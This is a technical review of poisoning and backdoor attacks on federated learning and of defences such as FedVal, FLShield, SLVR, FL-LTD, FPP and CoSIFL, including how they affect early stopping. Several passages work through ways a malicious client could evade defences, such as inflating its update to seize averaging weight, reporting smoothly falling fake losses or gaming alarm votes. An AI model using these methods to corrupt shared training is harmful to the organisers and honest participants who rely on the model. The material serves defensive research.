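Backdoors can be even easier to learn than correct labels. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), Li, Koren and colleagues added nine kinds of backdoor to 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images. In every case, the loss on the poisoned images fell much faster than the loss on clean ones, and for six of the nine it was almost zero after two passes through the data. A trigger that always comes with the same label is simpler to recognise than the features that distinguish cats from dogs. *BackdoorBench* (2024) found the same in most cases, but not always for BadNets, the fixed-trigger attack. A model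 that stops training early enough to avoid memorising errors would therefore often have learned the backdoor already.

Both studies used centralised training, where the poisoned images are present throughout. In a federation, averaging with honest updates can slow the attack. In the sketch experiments by Perifanis and Pavlidis, label flipping by all clients took effect early, but the backdoors were still getting stronger at the end. So an organiser can't assume that the model will learn deliberately wrong labels either early or late.

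Attackers can also choose when to use bad labels, whereas accidental errors are there from the start. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024) also found that late label flipping does more harm to the final model, provided the poisoning lasts long enough. *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) found that this generally held across eight kinds of model. A client could therefore supply clean labels until FedEFC has switched methods or FedES has assigned its quality scores, then start flipping labels.

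FedEFC is also vulnerable to the false reports described earlier, which could trigger the switch too early. The harm may be limited, because clients re-estimate their error rates every round and the estimates should improve as the model does.

A poisoned global model could do more damage, because FedEFC treats its confident predictions as the truth. Suppose the model already classifies 7s as 1s. An honest client with correctly labelled 7s would compare its labels with the predictions and conclude that many of its 7s are mislabelled 1s. The corrected loss would then stop penalising the model for classifying those images as 1s, so the client would no longer push it back towards the right answer.

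In FedES, the restrictions on local training run on the client's own machine, so a malicious client can ignore them. It can also manipulate the quality scores by multiplying its update by ten, which multiplies all the update's products by ten and makes the client's data look exceptionally clean. The server then rescales all the scores to run from 0 to 1, so one extreme score pushes the others down. Suppose 19 honest clients have raw scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and one attacker has a raw score of 10. After rescaling, the attacker has 1 and the honest clients have at most 0.1 each, or 0.95 in total. If all clients hold equal amounts of data, the attacker gets 1 / 1.95, or about 51%, of the weight in later averages.

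Meanwhile, the honest clients, with their low scores, would update few of their parameters and take very small steps. Cutting local training short can be harmful even without an attack on the scores. In *Local Epochs as Optimal Stopping* (2026), a study of how long clients should train within each round, a rule that let each client stop early ended at chance accuracy in all five CIFAR-10 runs.

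## Defences that check models with trusted data or clients' votes

Some defences against poisoning score models on data the attacker doesn't control, or on many clients' data with suspicious reports removed. Researchers have tested these defences under attack, but as filters for choosing which updates to merge. A server with these scores could also use them to decide when to stop training.

*Flotilla* (2025), which describes a software framework for federated learning on mixed hardware, comes closest to proposing this. It lists two separate uses for its validation scores, ending training once the global model reaches a target accuracy and helping the server spot malicious clients. The other defences below only filter, weight or reject updates.

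### Rejecting updates that hurt the server's score

Fang and colleagues adapted two older defences to their own attack. Both need trusted examples on the server and an upper limit c on the number of malicious clients. In each round, the server builds the global model with and without each client's model and tests both versions on the trusted examples. The client's impact is

impact = E(with the client) − E(without the client)

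where E is the error rate in error-based rejection and the loss in loss-based rejection. The server discards the c clients with the largest impact and merges the rest with its usual rule.

The test used MNIST, a linear classifier, 100 clients (20 of them malicious) and 100 trusted examples. The table gives the final test error under the partial-knowledge attack. "Both" means the server discards every client that either method rejects.

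| Aggregation rule | Attack designed for | No attack | Attack, no rejection | Error-based | Loss-based | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | Krum | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Trimmed mean | Trimmed mean | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Trimmed mean | Krum | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Median | Trimmed mean | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Under the trimmed mean, loss-based rejection undid all the damage from the attack designed for that rule, while error-based rejection hardly helped. This is probably because 100 examples are too few to measure error rates finely. Leaving out one of 100 clients barely changes the global model, so it may not change any of the 100 answers, and many clients then tie. The loss also depends on the model's confidence, so it changes even when no answer does. A stopping rule based on accuracy over 100 examples would face the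 same problem, because that accuracy can only move in steps of 0.01, ten times the δ in the earlier examples.

Neither method protected Krum. The malicious clients send near-copies of one bad model, so if the server leaves one out, Krum can select another, and the measured impact of each copy is close to zero. In other cases rejection increased the error, which Fang and colleagues attribute to removing honest clients' models.

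### FedVal and StratFL

Loss-based rejection needs a good guess at the number of malicious clients. Valadi, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *FedVal*, avoid this by weighting updates instead of discarding a fixed number. The server tests each client's model on a set with equal numbers of examples per class and gives it the score

S = Σⱼ [ max(1, (L̄ⱼ / L̄)^s₂) · s₁ · (L̄ⱼ − Lⱼ) / MADⱼ + C · s₁ ]

Lⱼ is the loss of the client's model on class j, L̄ⱼ and MADⱼ are the average and typical spread of all clients' losses on that class, and L̄ is the average loss over the whole set. Valadi and colleagues set s₁ and C to 3, so an average client gets 9 points per class. A client whose loss on a class is one MAD below average gets 12 points for it, and a client three MADs above average gets none. If the class has twice the average loss and s₂ is 3, the first factor is 2³ = 8, and the client one MAD below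 average gets 9 + 24 = 33 points instead of 12. The score thus gives much more weight to updates that improve the model on a neglected class.

When 20% of clients relabelled horses as deer, both FedVal and loss-based rejection almost eliminated the resulting errors. Under an untargeted attack, FedVal still converged with 80% of clients malicious, while loss-based rejection, set to discard 40% of clients, failed when 40% were malicious. FedVal can tolerate a malicious majority because it relies on the server's examples rather than on agreement among clients.

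FedVal also handled rare data well. In one CIFAR-10 test, 70% of clients had no examples of two classes. Accuracy on those classes stayed near zero with most methods, but FedVal learned them and loss-based rejection partly learned them. On a set of handwritten characters, FedVal raised accuracy on the rarest group, lowercase letters, from 32% under plain averaging to 53%. The comparison with loss-based rejection on that dataset somewhat favours FedVal, because FedVal's server set was balanced like the test set, while loss-based rejection used a set with the same uneven mix as the training data.

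Each round, FedVal tries several values of s₂ and keeps the one that gives the lowest loss on the server's examples. A patience rule could use that loss to decide when to stop training, although Valadi and colleagues don't suggest this. The loss would be slightly too low, because it is the lowest of several and comes from the same examples used to set the weights.

Twarakavi and Nadendla (2026), in *StratFL*, consider an attacker who misbehaves only intermittently. The server tests every client's model on 1,000 trusted examples and expects its loss to be at least 1% below that of the previous global model. It converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1, averages the client's last five numbers, and treats the result as the probability that the client is malicious. It then adjusts the clients' weights to reduce the loss it expects on the trusted examples. (As printed, the formula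 gives higher values to clients that improve the model, so a sign must be wrong somewhere.)

On MNIST, with ten clients and 50 rounds, accuracy stayed above 99% when up to seven clients were malicious but fell to 10% when nine were. On CIFAR-10, accuracy declined as the share of malicious clients grew, but it declined less than under the competing defences when no more than half the clients were malicious. The server's assessment of each client stabilised within ten rounds.

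The attacker could choose anything from an honest update to a fully reversed one, but it always started halfway between them, with an update of zero. A client that behaves honestly until the server trusts it might attack more effectively. Twarakavi and Nadendla leave data poisoning and backdoors to future work.

The 1% requirement could also mislead the server near the end of training. Once the model stops improving, even honest clients can't reduce its loss by 1% a round, so they start to fail the test just when the server has to decide whether to stop. StratFL's conversion reduces this problem, because a client whose loss barely changes gets a number near 0.5.

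### The limits of a small trusted set

A filter needs far fewer examples than a stopping rule because it mostly has to distinguish badly damaged models from sound ones in the same round. In FedVal's tests, one example per class was enough against an untargeted attack and 75 in total were enough against the relabelled horses, so Valadi and colleagues recommend about ten per class. A stopping rule has to detect small differences between successive rounds, but with ten examples of a class and a true accuracy of 0.80, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

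Using the same examples in every round removes only some of this noise. Suppose two successive models are equally good, but on 1% of inputs one is right and the other is wrong. On 1,000 examples, about ten results change, and the score typically moves by about 0.003 by chance. That is three times the earlier δ, so the organiser would need a larger δ, more examples or an average over several rounds.

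A score is also too optimistic if the server uses the same examples to choose updates and to judge the result. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by splitting the server's data. It uses one part to measure the loss of each client's model, sorts the models into a low-loss and a high-loss group, and merges only the low-loss group. It uses the other part to measure the merged model's accuracy after every round.

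In Kritharakis and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, five of ten clients reversed their updates from round 15 onwards. Accuracy after that point averaged 65.5%, compared with 67.0% without an attack and 1.9% under plain averaging. A patience rule could use this accuracy directly, since it comes from trusted data not used in the filtering, but Kritharakis and colleagues use it only to compare defences.

The analysis also bounds the error caused by a mismatch between the server's data and the clients' data. If the server's loss is always within g of the true loss, the measured difference in loss between two models can be off by up to 2g. A patience rule with a δ smaller than 2g may therefore count an improvement that isn't real. Collecting more examples reduces g only if they resemble the clients' data, and the experiments used only IID data.

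An unrepresentative trusted set can hide serious damage. If only ten of 1,000 trusted images are 7s, a fall in accuracy on 7s from 80% to 20% lowers overall accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, and a small improvement on the other digits cancels it. Generated images could fill such gaps only if the generator produces realistic examples of the missing kinds of image.

A trusted set can also make honest clients look harmful. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening* (Shrestha and Joshi, 2026) measured this with 50 clients, ten of whom labelled every digit as the next one up. The server applied each update alone and measured the change in accuracy on 1,000 trusted images. Requiring every update to raise accuracy would exclude honest clients whose unusual data help only when combined with other clients' data, so the server rejected only updates that did far worse than the round's median or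 differed too much from the others in direction or size.

Even this milder rule excluded many honest clients when their data varied widely. It accepted 90.3% of honest updates when the data were moderately uneven but only 76.9% when they were severely uneven. The share of malicious updates it rejected also fell, from 95.8% to 88.6%. In the severe case, final accuracy was 95.3%, about one percentage point lower than when the server accepted every update and gave less weight to clients it trusted less.

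### Letting clients vote on the global model

Clients' data are usually more varied than anything the server holds, so *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020), an early defence of this kind, lets clients vote on each round's global model. Each client in a random group tests the model on its own private data, compares the mistakes in each class with those of recent models, and votes to reject the model if the pattern has changed too much. If enough clients vote to reject it, the server discards the round and keeps the previous model, which is the mildest form of rollback.

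Voters see only the merged model, so the method works with secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server. Andreina and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 and handwritten characters against a backdoor planted by model replacement. With the best settings, it detected every attack and wrongly rejected fewer than 5% of clean models. No voter had any examples of the backdoor, but planting it changed the model's mistakes on ordinary images, and the voters detected that change. The method also worked when voting began only after the model had matured.

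Clients can lie by voting to reject a good model or to accept a poisoned one, so BaFFLe assumes that most clients in each round are honest. Suppose ten clients vote and up to three may lie. The server must require at least four votes to reject a model, or the liars could veto every round. If the liars then approve a poisoned model, at least four of the seven honest voters have to notice the problem. The vote would miss damage to a class that only two of them have data for.

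Kabir and colleagues also point out that if attackers take part in every round, voters may reject every model, and training makes no progress. Rejected rounds would also interfere with a patience rule, because each one leaves the model unchanged and raises the counter. With a patience of ten, attackers could end training by poisoning ten rounds in a row, even if voters caught every attempt. If the server doesn't count rejected rounds, attackers can stall training until it reaches its maximum length.

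### FLShield's class-by-class reports

FLShield, the defence that Kabir and colleagues propose, sends blended models to the clients that act as validators. It does this because the global model may be poisoned in every round, and a malicious validator could use an individual client's model to reconstruct that client's training data. In one version, each blend takes 25% from one client's update and 75% from the others, with more weight on similar updates. In the other, the server groups similar updates and averages each group.

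The other problem is whether to believe the validators. Honest validators with different data can give very different overall scores, which makes lies hard to spot. FLShield asks for a separate result for each class j:

improvement on class j = average of [loss of previous global model − loss of blended model]

Each validator calculates this average over its own examples of the class. The server removes reports that look like outliers, averages the rest, and judges each blended model by its worst class. Suppose a model lowers the loss by 0.02 on each of nine digits but raises it by 0.30 on 7s. Its average loss over all ten digits rises by only 0.012, but the server judges it by the 0.30 rise on 7s. The server keeps the half of the models with the best worst-class results and merges the client updates that went into them.

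The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with 40% of clients malicious. In the label-flipping attack, the malicious clients relabelled cars as trucks. The first row gives the results when the researchers removed every malicious update themselves.

| Method | Flipping: accuracy | Flipping: recall for cars | Backdoor: accuracy | Backdoor: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect removal | 78.8% | 83.6% | 79.1% | 2.8% |
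| Plain averaging | 76.2% | 50.7% | 78.9% | 66.3% |
| FLShield, one blend per client | 78.7% | 83.6% | 77.9% | 1.7% |
| FLShield, grouped | 79.0% | 81.1% | 79.8% | 1.7% |

Overall accuracy would have been a poor guide to the backdoor, which worked two thirds of the time under plain averaging even though accuracy was almost the same as with perfect removal (78.94% versus 79.06%). FLShield also withstood an untargeted attack that cut accuracy under plain averaging to 15%, and label flipping on Fashion-MNIST with up to 45% of clients malicious.

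Using loss was essential, as it was in Fang and colleagues' tests. When Kabir and colleagues measured each class's change in accuracy instead, the server accepted 26% of the malicious models, and recall for cars fell to 25%.

Lying validators did little damage to FLShield as long as the server removed outlying reports. Kabir and colleagues tested two strategies for lying, one that optimised false reports to pass the outlier check and one that changed true reports as little as possible. In the worst case, the share of malicious updates that FLShield caught fell from 100% to 90%, and the backdoor's success rate rose to only 2.5%. Without the outlier check, FLShield caught 10% of malicious updates in a label-flipping test, and recall for cars fell to 16%.

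Class-by-class reports also help with non-IID data. In one test, half of each client's data came from a single class, yet validators with different main classes gave almost the same reports. But every client in that test had examples of the other classes. When a validator has too few examples of a class, the server estimates the missing result from other reports. If only two validators hold a rare class and one of them lies, the server has little basis for deciding which to believe.

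Kabir and colleagues don't use the reports to decide when to stop training. But validators already measure the previous global model's loss on each class, so they could report those losses with almost no extra work, and the server could apply a patience rule to the accepted reports.

### Checking updates on private data

Choi and colleagues address the same privacy problem with cryptography. In SLVR, clients split their updates and some validation examples into encoded shares and send them to several computers. The computers can jointly calculate a model's accuracy, but no single computer has access to the model or the examples. If most of the computers are honest, they reveal only the final merged model.

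With m clients, of whom m_c may be malicious, SLVR checks each update on data from 2m_c + 1 randomly chosen clients. To score an update, it measures the gain in accuracy over the previous global model on each chosen client's data, drops the m_c/2 highest and m_c/2 lowest results, and averages the rest. SLVR keeps the m − m_c best-scoring updates, matching the expected number of honest clients, and also limits their size.

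The trimming can fail if a panel contains too many malicious clients. With ten malicious clients out of 100, each panel has 21 members, and trimming removes the five highest and five lowest results. About one panel in 200 includes six or more malicious members. If six of them report the maximum gain of 1.0 for a malicious update, one false result remains among the 11 that SLVR averages and raises the score by about 0.09, which is a large advantage late in training, when honest gains are small.

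SLVR still performed well when Choi and colleagues let malicious clients set their validation results directly, giving 1 to malicious updates and −1 to honest ones. With 10% of clients malicious, accuracy after 500 rounds was 97% on MNIST and 73% on CIFAR-10, while none of the competing defences reached 30% on CIFAR-10. With 20% malicious, accuracy after 1,000 rounds was 97% on MNIST and 72% on CIFAR-10. They also tested noise, reversed updates and label flipping, but not backdoors.

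They also tested SLVR on changing data. Training began with 100 clients holding MNIST digits, and groups of 20 later switched to photographs of house numbers. Two defences that set their limits using a fixed MNIST set on the server rejected every update from the switched clients. A server that used accuracy on that set to decide when to stop could also have ended training before the model learned the new images. SLVR adapted because its validation data changed with the clients. However, Choi and colleagues switched off its limit on update size for this test, so it isn't clear that SLVR adapts this well with full protection.

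The cryptography makes the accuracy checks slow. With 20 clients and ResNet-18, a mid-sized image classifier, the checks took about seven minutes a round on a simulated local network and 58 minutes on a simulated long-distance one, even with only ten validation examples per client. Choi and colleagues note that the system could run many of the checks in parallel.

A stopping rule would need much less computation, because it scores only one global model per round instead of every client's model. SLVR already calculates the previous global model's accuracy on each panel member's data to work out the gains, but keeps the result secret. It could reveal only a trimmed average of those accuracies, though Choi and colleagues don't propose this.

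### Applying patience to accepted validators

This example shows one untested way a server could turn such checks into a stopping signal. Ten equally weighted clinics report the global model's accuracy each round. Six have typical patients, two treat a rare form of the disease, and two lie to prolong training. The server averages only the reports within 0.2 of the median, then applies a patience rule with a δ of 0.001. Patience is 2 to keep the example short, although Lee and colleagues found that 5 to 10 worked best with their generated images.

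| Round | Six typical clinics | Two rare-disease clinics | Two liars | Average of all ten | Average of accepted reports | Average of all eight honest clinics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.560 | 0.800 | 0.675 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.600 | 0.820 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.640 | 0.830 | 0.725 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.676 | 0.830 | 0.745 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.712 | 0.830 | 0.765 |

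The filter excludes the lying clients, whose scores account for more than half of the rise in the overall average after round 3. But it also excludes the two rare-disease clinics, because their scores are more than 0.2 from the median. The average of the accepted scores levels off at round 3, so the server stops after round 5 and keeps the model from round 3. That model is 41% accurate for the rare-disease clinics, whose accuracy had reached 57% by round 5 and was still rising. Using the median of all ten scores would have led to the same decision.

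Excluding honest minorities is a new failure, since a plain average would at least have counted the rare-disease clinics for a fifth of the score. Comparing reports disease by disease, as FLShield compares classes, would help if these clinics differed only in seeing more patients with the rare form, but not if they also used different scanners that made the same disease look different in their images.

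The organiser could plot the excluded clinics' scores separately and, if they were still rising, investigate. With ten clinics, someone can call the four excluded ones and ask to see their test cases. Nobody can check each client when there are thousands of phones, and delaying the stop until the excluded scores level off would let dishonest clients prolong training again.

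## Defences that watch clients over time and undo rounds

A clinic with unusual patients reports unusual scores in every round, so its scores differ from other clinics' but not from its own earlier ones. A server that compares each client with its own history can look for sudden changes in behaviour without flagging such a clinic. It can also compare the global model with earlier versions and undo a round that makes the model abruptly worse. The server is then testing for a sudden problem rather than for a plateau in the average.

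### Watching each client's loss

FL-LTD, the method in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, relies entirely on the training losses that clients report. After each round, the server computes the relative change in each client's loss:

Δ = |ℓ_t − ℓ_(t−1)| / (ℓ_(t−1) + ε)

Here ℓ_t is the loss the client reports in round t, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A loss that falls from 0.80 to 0.72 gives a Δ of 0.10, and one that jumps from 0.80 to 2.40 gives a Δ of 2. The server flags a client if Δ is above a high threshold, which may mean poisoning, or below a low one, which may mean the client isn't really training. The low threshold applies only while the client's loss is above a set minimum, because honest losses also level off once the model is good.

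A flag sets the client's counter to a fixed number, and the counter drops by one in each round without a new flag. Until the counter reaches zero, the client's update has a reduced weight in the average. If one of five clients is flagged and its weight drops from 1 to 0.1, its share of the total falls from 20% to 0.1 / 4.1, or about 2%. An attacker therefore can't regain its full weight by behaving well for a single round, while an honest client flagged by accident recovers after a few rounds without another flag.

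The test used MNIST with non-IID data, five clients and 20 rounds. One client manipulated its reported loss, which produced visible spikes in Δ. Final accuracy was 0.84 with FL-LTD and 0.41 with FedAvg. The cause of this difference is unclear. FedAvg ignores reported losses when it merges updates, so false losses alone can't have lowered its accuracy. The malicious client must also have harmed the model in some way that is missing from the description of the attack.

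A client that reports a false loss that falls smoothly would escape FL-LTD. Suppose it starts at 2.3 and reports a loss 5% lower each round, reaching about 0.82 after 20 rounds. Its Δ is always 0.05, so with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.5 the server never flags it. FL-LTD doesn't examine the updates, so this client could send any update.

Falsely reporting a smoothly falling loss may even increase the attacker's share of the average. If four honest clients' losses level off above the set minimum, the server flags all four and cuts their weights to 0.1. The attacker, whose loss still appears to be falling, keeps a weight of 1 and controls 1 / 1.4, or 71%, of the average. This could happen at the plateau, when the organiser is deciding whether to stop. Raising the minimum loss would prevent this but also let more idle clients go unnoticed.

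A defence that checks clients' updates as well as their reported losses can withstand plausible false reports. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) tests one such defence, FedLAW, on MNIST with 200 clients and highly non-IID data. FedLAW adjusts each client's weight using both its loss and the direction of its update. The malicious clients, 40% of the total, reversed their updates and reported losses either equal to the honest average or up to one standard deviation below it. Their weights collapsed at about round 22 when they reported the honest average and at about round 28 when they reported lower losses. Reporting lower losses therefore delayed the collapse by only about six rounds, but even the faster collapse took more rounds than FL-LTD's entire test.

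### Cancelling a bad round

The rollback system in *Fast, Private, and Protected*, called FPP, judges the global model instead of individual clients. Its server never needs to see a single client's update, so it works with secure aggregation. In the main experiments, which had 12 clients, each round went as follows:

1. The server picks nine clients, favouring those with good reputations, and each measures the current global model's loss on its own data.
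2. The server averages the nine losses. If the average is more than 1.25 times that of the last approved model, the server discards the current model and restores the approved one. Otherwise the current model becomes the approved one.
3. Clients that trained in the previous round have their reputations multiplied by 0.85 if the server discarded the result, or by 1.2, up to a maximum of 1, if it approved it.
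4. The six clients with the highest losses train the model, because they have the most to gain, and the server averages their updates.

After a cancelled round, the server chooses clients again before training resumes. Honest clients that trained alongside an attacker lose reputation too, but they regain it in later rounds.

The experiments used artificial data with ten numerical features and six classes. Without attackers, FPP and FedAvg both reached about 80% accuracy. When one client sent random noise, FPP and a trimmed mean still came close to 80%, a median reached about 60%, and FedAvg failed completely. FPP also recovered when the attacker reversed its updates. The trimmed mean apparently did better under attack than without an attacker, when it reached only about 60%. This suggests that results varied a lot between runs.

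The attacker's reputation fell to about 0.05, while honest clients stayed at 0.85 or above. A fall from 1 to 0.05 takes at least 18 penalties, so the server must have cancelled about that many rounds by the time the attacker rarely took part. Cancelling rounds uses a lot of computation, but letting attacked rounds stand may be worse, because training in the same experiments sometimes failed to recover from a severe attack even after several rounds without one.

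The attackers corrupted their updates, but the study describes no test in which they also lied about the loss. A single client could cancel a round by reporting a plausible false loss. Suppose the last approved average was 0.50, so the server discards the model if the new average exceeds 0.625. If eight honest clients report 0.50, the ninth can cancel the round by reporting 1.63. A model that guesses at random among six classes has a loss of 1.79, so an honest client with difficult data might also report 1.63.

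Each penalty would then fall on honest clients. Only clients that trained in the previous round lose reputation, and the server chooses the clients with the highest losses to train. A lying client can report a high loss to cancel the round, then a low one when the server chooses again, so that it avoids training. It keeps its reputation of 1 and can cancel the next round too. If it did this every round, it would block training entirely.

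Lying clients can also protect a bad model by reporting a loss of 0. With one liar among the nine clients, the honest clients' loss can rise by 41% before the server cancels the round, and with three it can rise by 88%. The server sees each client's reported loss, so it could limit both kinds of lie by using the median of the reported losses.

Even if every client is honest, the server may undo good rounds. Suppose clients' losses vary with a standard deviation of half their mean, and the server averages the losses of a different random nine clients from a large population each time. Each average would exceed the one before it by more than 25% about 17% of the time, even if the model hadn't changed. With 32 clients, the number FPP used in a larger test without attackers, this would happen about 4% of the time.

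The rule can also fail when no client lies. Because each approved model sets the standard for the next one, the loss can rise by 24% in every round without triggering a cancellation, nearly tripling after five rounds. Comparing each model with the best one so far would fix this, but it would not help against an attack like Fang's, under which training error kept falling, or against a backdoor, which FPP's developers leave to future work.

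### Deciding between alarms and silence

Clients can also raise the alarm themselves. In *CoSIFL* (Xie, Zhang and Yin, 2025), each client keeps a private test set and its own model from the previous round. When a new global model arrives, the client tests both models on that set. If the global model's accuracy is too far below that of the client's own model, for example below 0.72 when its own model scores 0.80, the client sends an alarm and continues training from its own model.

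The server doesn't simply count alarms, because malicious clients can raise false ones or stay silent after an attack. It compares the accuracies of the clients' local models. With a tolerance of 10%, the decision works like this:

| Situation | Server's conclusion | What the server does |
|---|---|---|
| No client raises an alarm | The global model is probably sound | Adds every client's update |
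| Alarming clients' models are all within 10% of the best among them, and the best silent client's model matches or comes within 10% of that best | The alarms are false | Keeps the global model and adds only silent clients' updates |
| Alarming clients' models are all within 10% of the best among them, and every silent client's model is more than 10% worse | The silent clients are malicious | Returns to the previous global model and adds only alarming clients' updates |
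| Alarming clients' models differ by more than 10% | The global model is unsafe, and some alarming clients are malicious | Returns to the previous global model and adds updates only from alarming clients close to the best |

These comparisons need accuracies that the attacker can't falsify, and Xie and colleagues don't make clear where the accuracies come from. *Siren* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2021), an earlier client-alarm system, gives the server its own small test set for this purpose. With 40% of clients malicious, Siren reached 90.94% accuracy, compared with 91.46% in a run without attacks.

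Even if the accuracies were trustworthy, attackers could still manipulate the rules. Suppose an attack has damaged the global model, every honest client raises an alarm, and the best of their models scores 0.80. If one malicious client raises no alarm and submits a model that scores 0.75, the server dismisses all the alarms, keeps the damaged model, and adds only the malicious clients' updates.

Two malicious clients could also cancel a good round. Suppose eight honest clients stay silent because the global model is fine, while two malicious clients raise alarms with models that score 0.80 and 0.30. These two clients disagree, so the server returns to the previous model, ignores the eight honest clients and accepts the update from the malicious client with the better model. CoSIFL bans clients that the server repeatedly judges malicious, so it might eventually ban the honest ones.

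Xie and colleagues tested simpler attacks. One of their experiments bears on whether early damage is permanent. Ten clients with IID data trained for ten rounds with no defence while one malicious client reversed its updates, and accuracy collapsed. After the server switched the defence on, accuracy rose quickly, began to settle from round 22 and reached about 90% by round 50. Accuracy recovered more slowly with an improved version of Siren, and didn't recover at all with several other defences.

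Training could therefore still produce a good model after ten rounds of severe poisoning, at least with one attacker among ten clients. A patience rule could have prevented this, because with a patience of ten and accuracy falling from the start, it would have ended training at about the time the server switched on the defence.

### Estimating when an attack began

All these systems react to a large change between one round and the next. A statistical test can detect smaller changes by adding up evidence over many steps, and can also estimate when they began. Bonnerjee, Karmakar and Wu (2026), in *Sharp Gaussian approximations for Decentralized Federated Learning*, developed such a test for networks in which clients exchange models with their neighbours instead of a server.

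Let Ȳ_t be the average of the clients' mean model over steps 1 to t. At each step, the test computes

R_t = max over s ≤ t of s · |Ȳ_s − Ȳ_t|

A large R_t means the model's average position up to some earlier step s differs from its average position up to now. The step s that gives the largest value is the estimated start of the attack.

The test sets its alarm threshold by simulating many attack-free runs as random paths with a normal distribution. Bonnerjee and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, such paths can closely approximate the model's ordinary fluctuations throughout training. The threshold is the value that 95% of the simulated paths stay below, plus a safety margin.

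The delay comes from averaging over the whole past. Suppose a parameter stays at 2 for 250 steps and an attack then moves it to 3. Ignoring random fluctuations, R_t is 250 · (1 − 250/t), which is about 42 at step 300, 94 at step 400 and 125 at step 500. If the threshold is 90, the alarm comes at step 391, 140 steps after the parameter moved. A lower threshold would trigger the alarm sooner but cause more false alarms. In real training the model also takes time to move, since later steps are smaller.

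Bonnerjee and colleagues simulated ten clients that fitted a two-parameter model for 500 steps. At step 250, five clients' data changed, which shifted their correct parameter values by a fixed amount. The table gives averages over 500 runs, with the range containing 95% of results in brackets.

| Size of shift | Probability of an alarm | Estimated start of attack | Step at which the alarm came |
|---|---|---|---|
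| None | 0.046 | – | – |
| 0.5 | 0.172 | 201 (59–291) | 401 (141–497) |
| 1 | 0.966 | 265 (144–309) | 412 (345–482) |
| 2 | 1 | 250 (119–287) | 356 (311–398) |
| 3 | 1 | 250 (94–276) | 335 (283–367) |

The test missed the smallest shift in 83% of runs. Some of the alarms it raised in that setting came before the attack, so they were false. For a shift of 1, it almost always raised an alarm, but 162 steps late on average. The clients exchanged models every 20 steps, so the attack had affected about eight exchanges by then.

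The estimated start is much more useful than the alarm for choosing which model to keep. With a shift of 1, the model at the time of the alarm has gone through about 162 poisoned steps, while the model from the average estimated start has gone through only 15. The estimate can be nearly 60 steps too late, so an organiser should go back further. Returning to 60 steps before the estimate would usually give a model from before the attack, but would discard 45 honest steps on average.

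The test also detected label flipping on MNIST. Three of five clients swapped the labels of several digits from step 50 of 200. The test raised an alarm in 90% of runs, at step 96 on average, and estimated that the attack began at about step 58. However, the classifier was very small, each image was reduced to three numbers, and the test needed a warm-up phase to measure normal fluctuations. It isn't known whether the test would work on a neural network with millions of parameters. An attack that begins at the first step may also cause no change for the test to detect.

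The delay conflicts with early stopping. If training had ended at step 400 in the simulation, a shift of 1 would often have gone unnoticed, because the average alarm came at step 412. An attacker can exploit the delay by starting late. In the one-parameter example, an attack that begins at step 400 raises R_t only to 80 by step 500, below the threshold of 90. Label flipping in the last rounds, which Tolpegin and colleagues found especially harmful, would be hard to catch this way.

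### Which model to go back to

A server can return to a clean model only if it has saved one. FPP keeps a single approved checkpoint and replaces it after every successful round. If an alarm comes eight rounds late, that checkpoint is probably poisoned as well. Keeping a checkpoint from every round solves this and takes little storage for small models. For large models, the server could keep every recent checkpoint and only occasional older ones.

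A checkpoint approved for its accuracy may still be unsafe. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that gradually makes a model fragile while its accuracy stays normal. A single update computed from unaltered data then ruins the model. In a simulation of continuous training on CIFAR-10, that update cut accuracy from 82% to 28%. A rollback triggered by the drop would restore the last approved model, but that model would be just as fragile, and a similar update could break it again.

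Rollback can't fully replace early stopping, because it doesn't decide when training should end. FPP runs for a preset number of rounds. Once the model has levelled off, the server keeps approving rounds that make no real progress, and each one gives an attacker another chance to plant a backdoor. An organiser who adds a patience rule also has to decide whether cancelled rounds count towards it, the same problem that rejected rounds pose in BaFFLe.

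Some newer methods try to keep honest clients' work when the server undoes rounds. *PDLRecover* (2025) describes how earlier methods rebuild a model after an attack. The server stores the global model and every client's update from each round. Once it identifies the malicious clients, it uses these records to reconstruct training without them, estimating what the other clients would have sent if there had been no attack. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) applies this to a limited window of rounds, and has clients compute real updates in the last few rounds of the window to correct the estimates. *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (2026) instead has the organiser stop training once it finds the malicious clients, then remove their influence from the current model.

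These methods make it less important to choose the right round, but they require the malicious clients to be identified. Bonnerjee and colleagues' test doesn't identify them, and the reputations in FPP do so only gradually. Rebuilding from records also requires the server to store individual updates, which can reveal clients' private data. The server can't store individual updates under secure aggregation, but the organiser can still go back to an old checkpoint and repeat the lost rounds.
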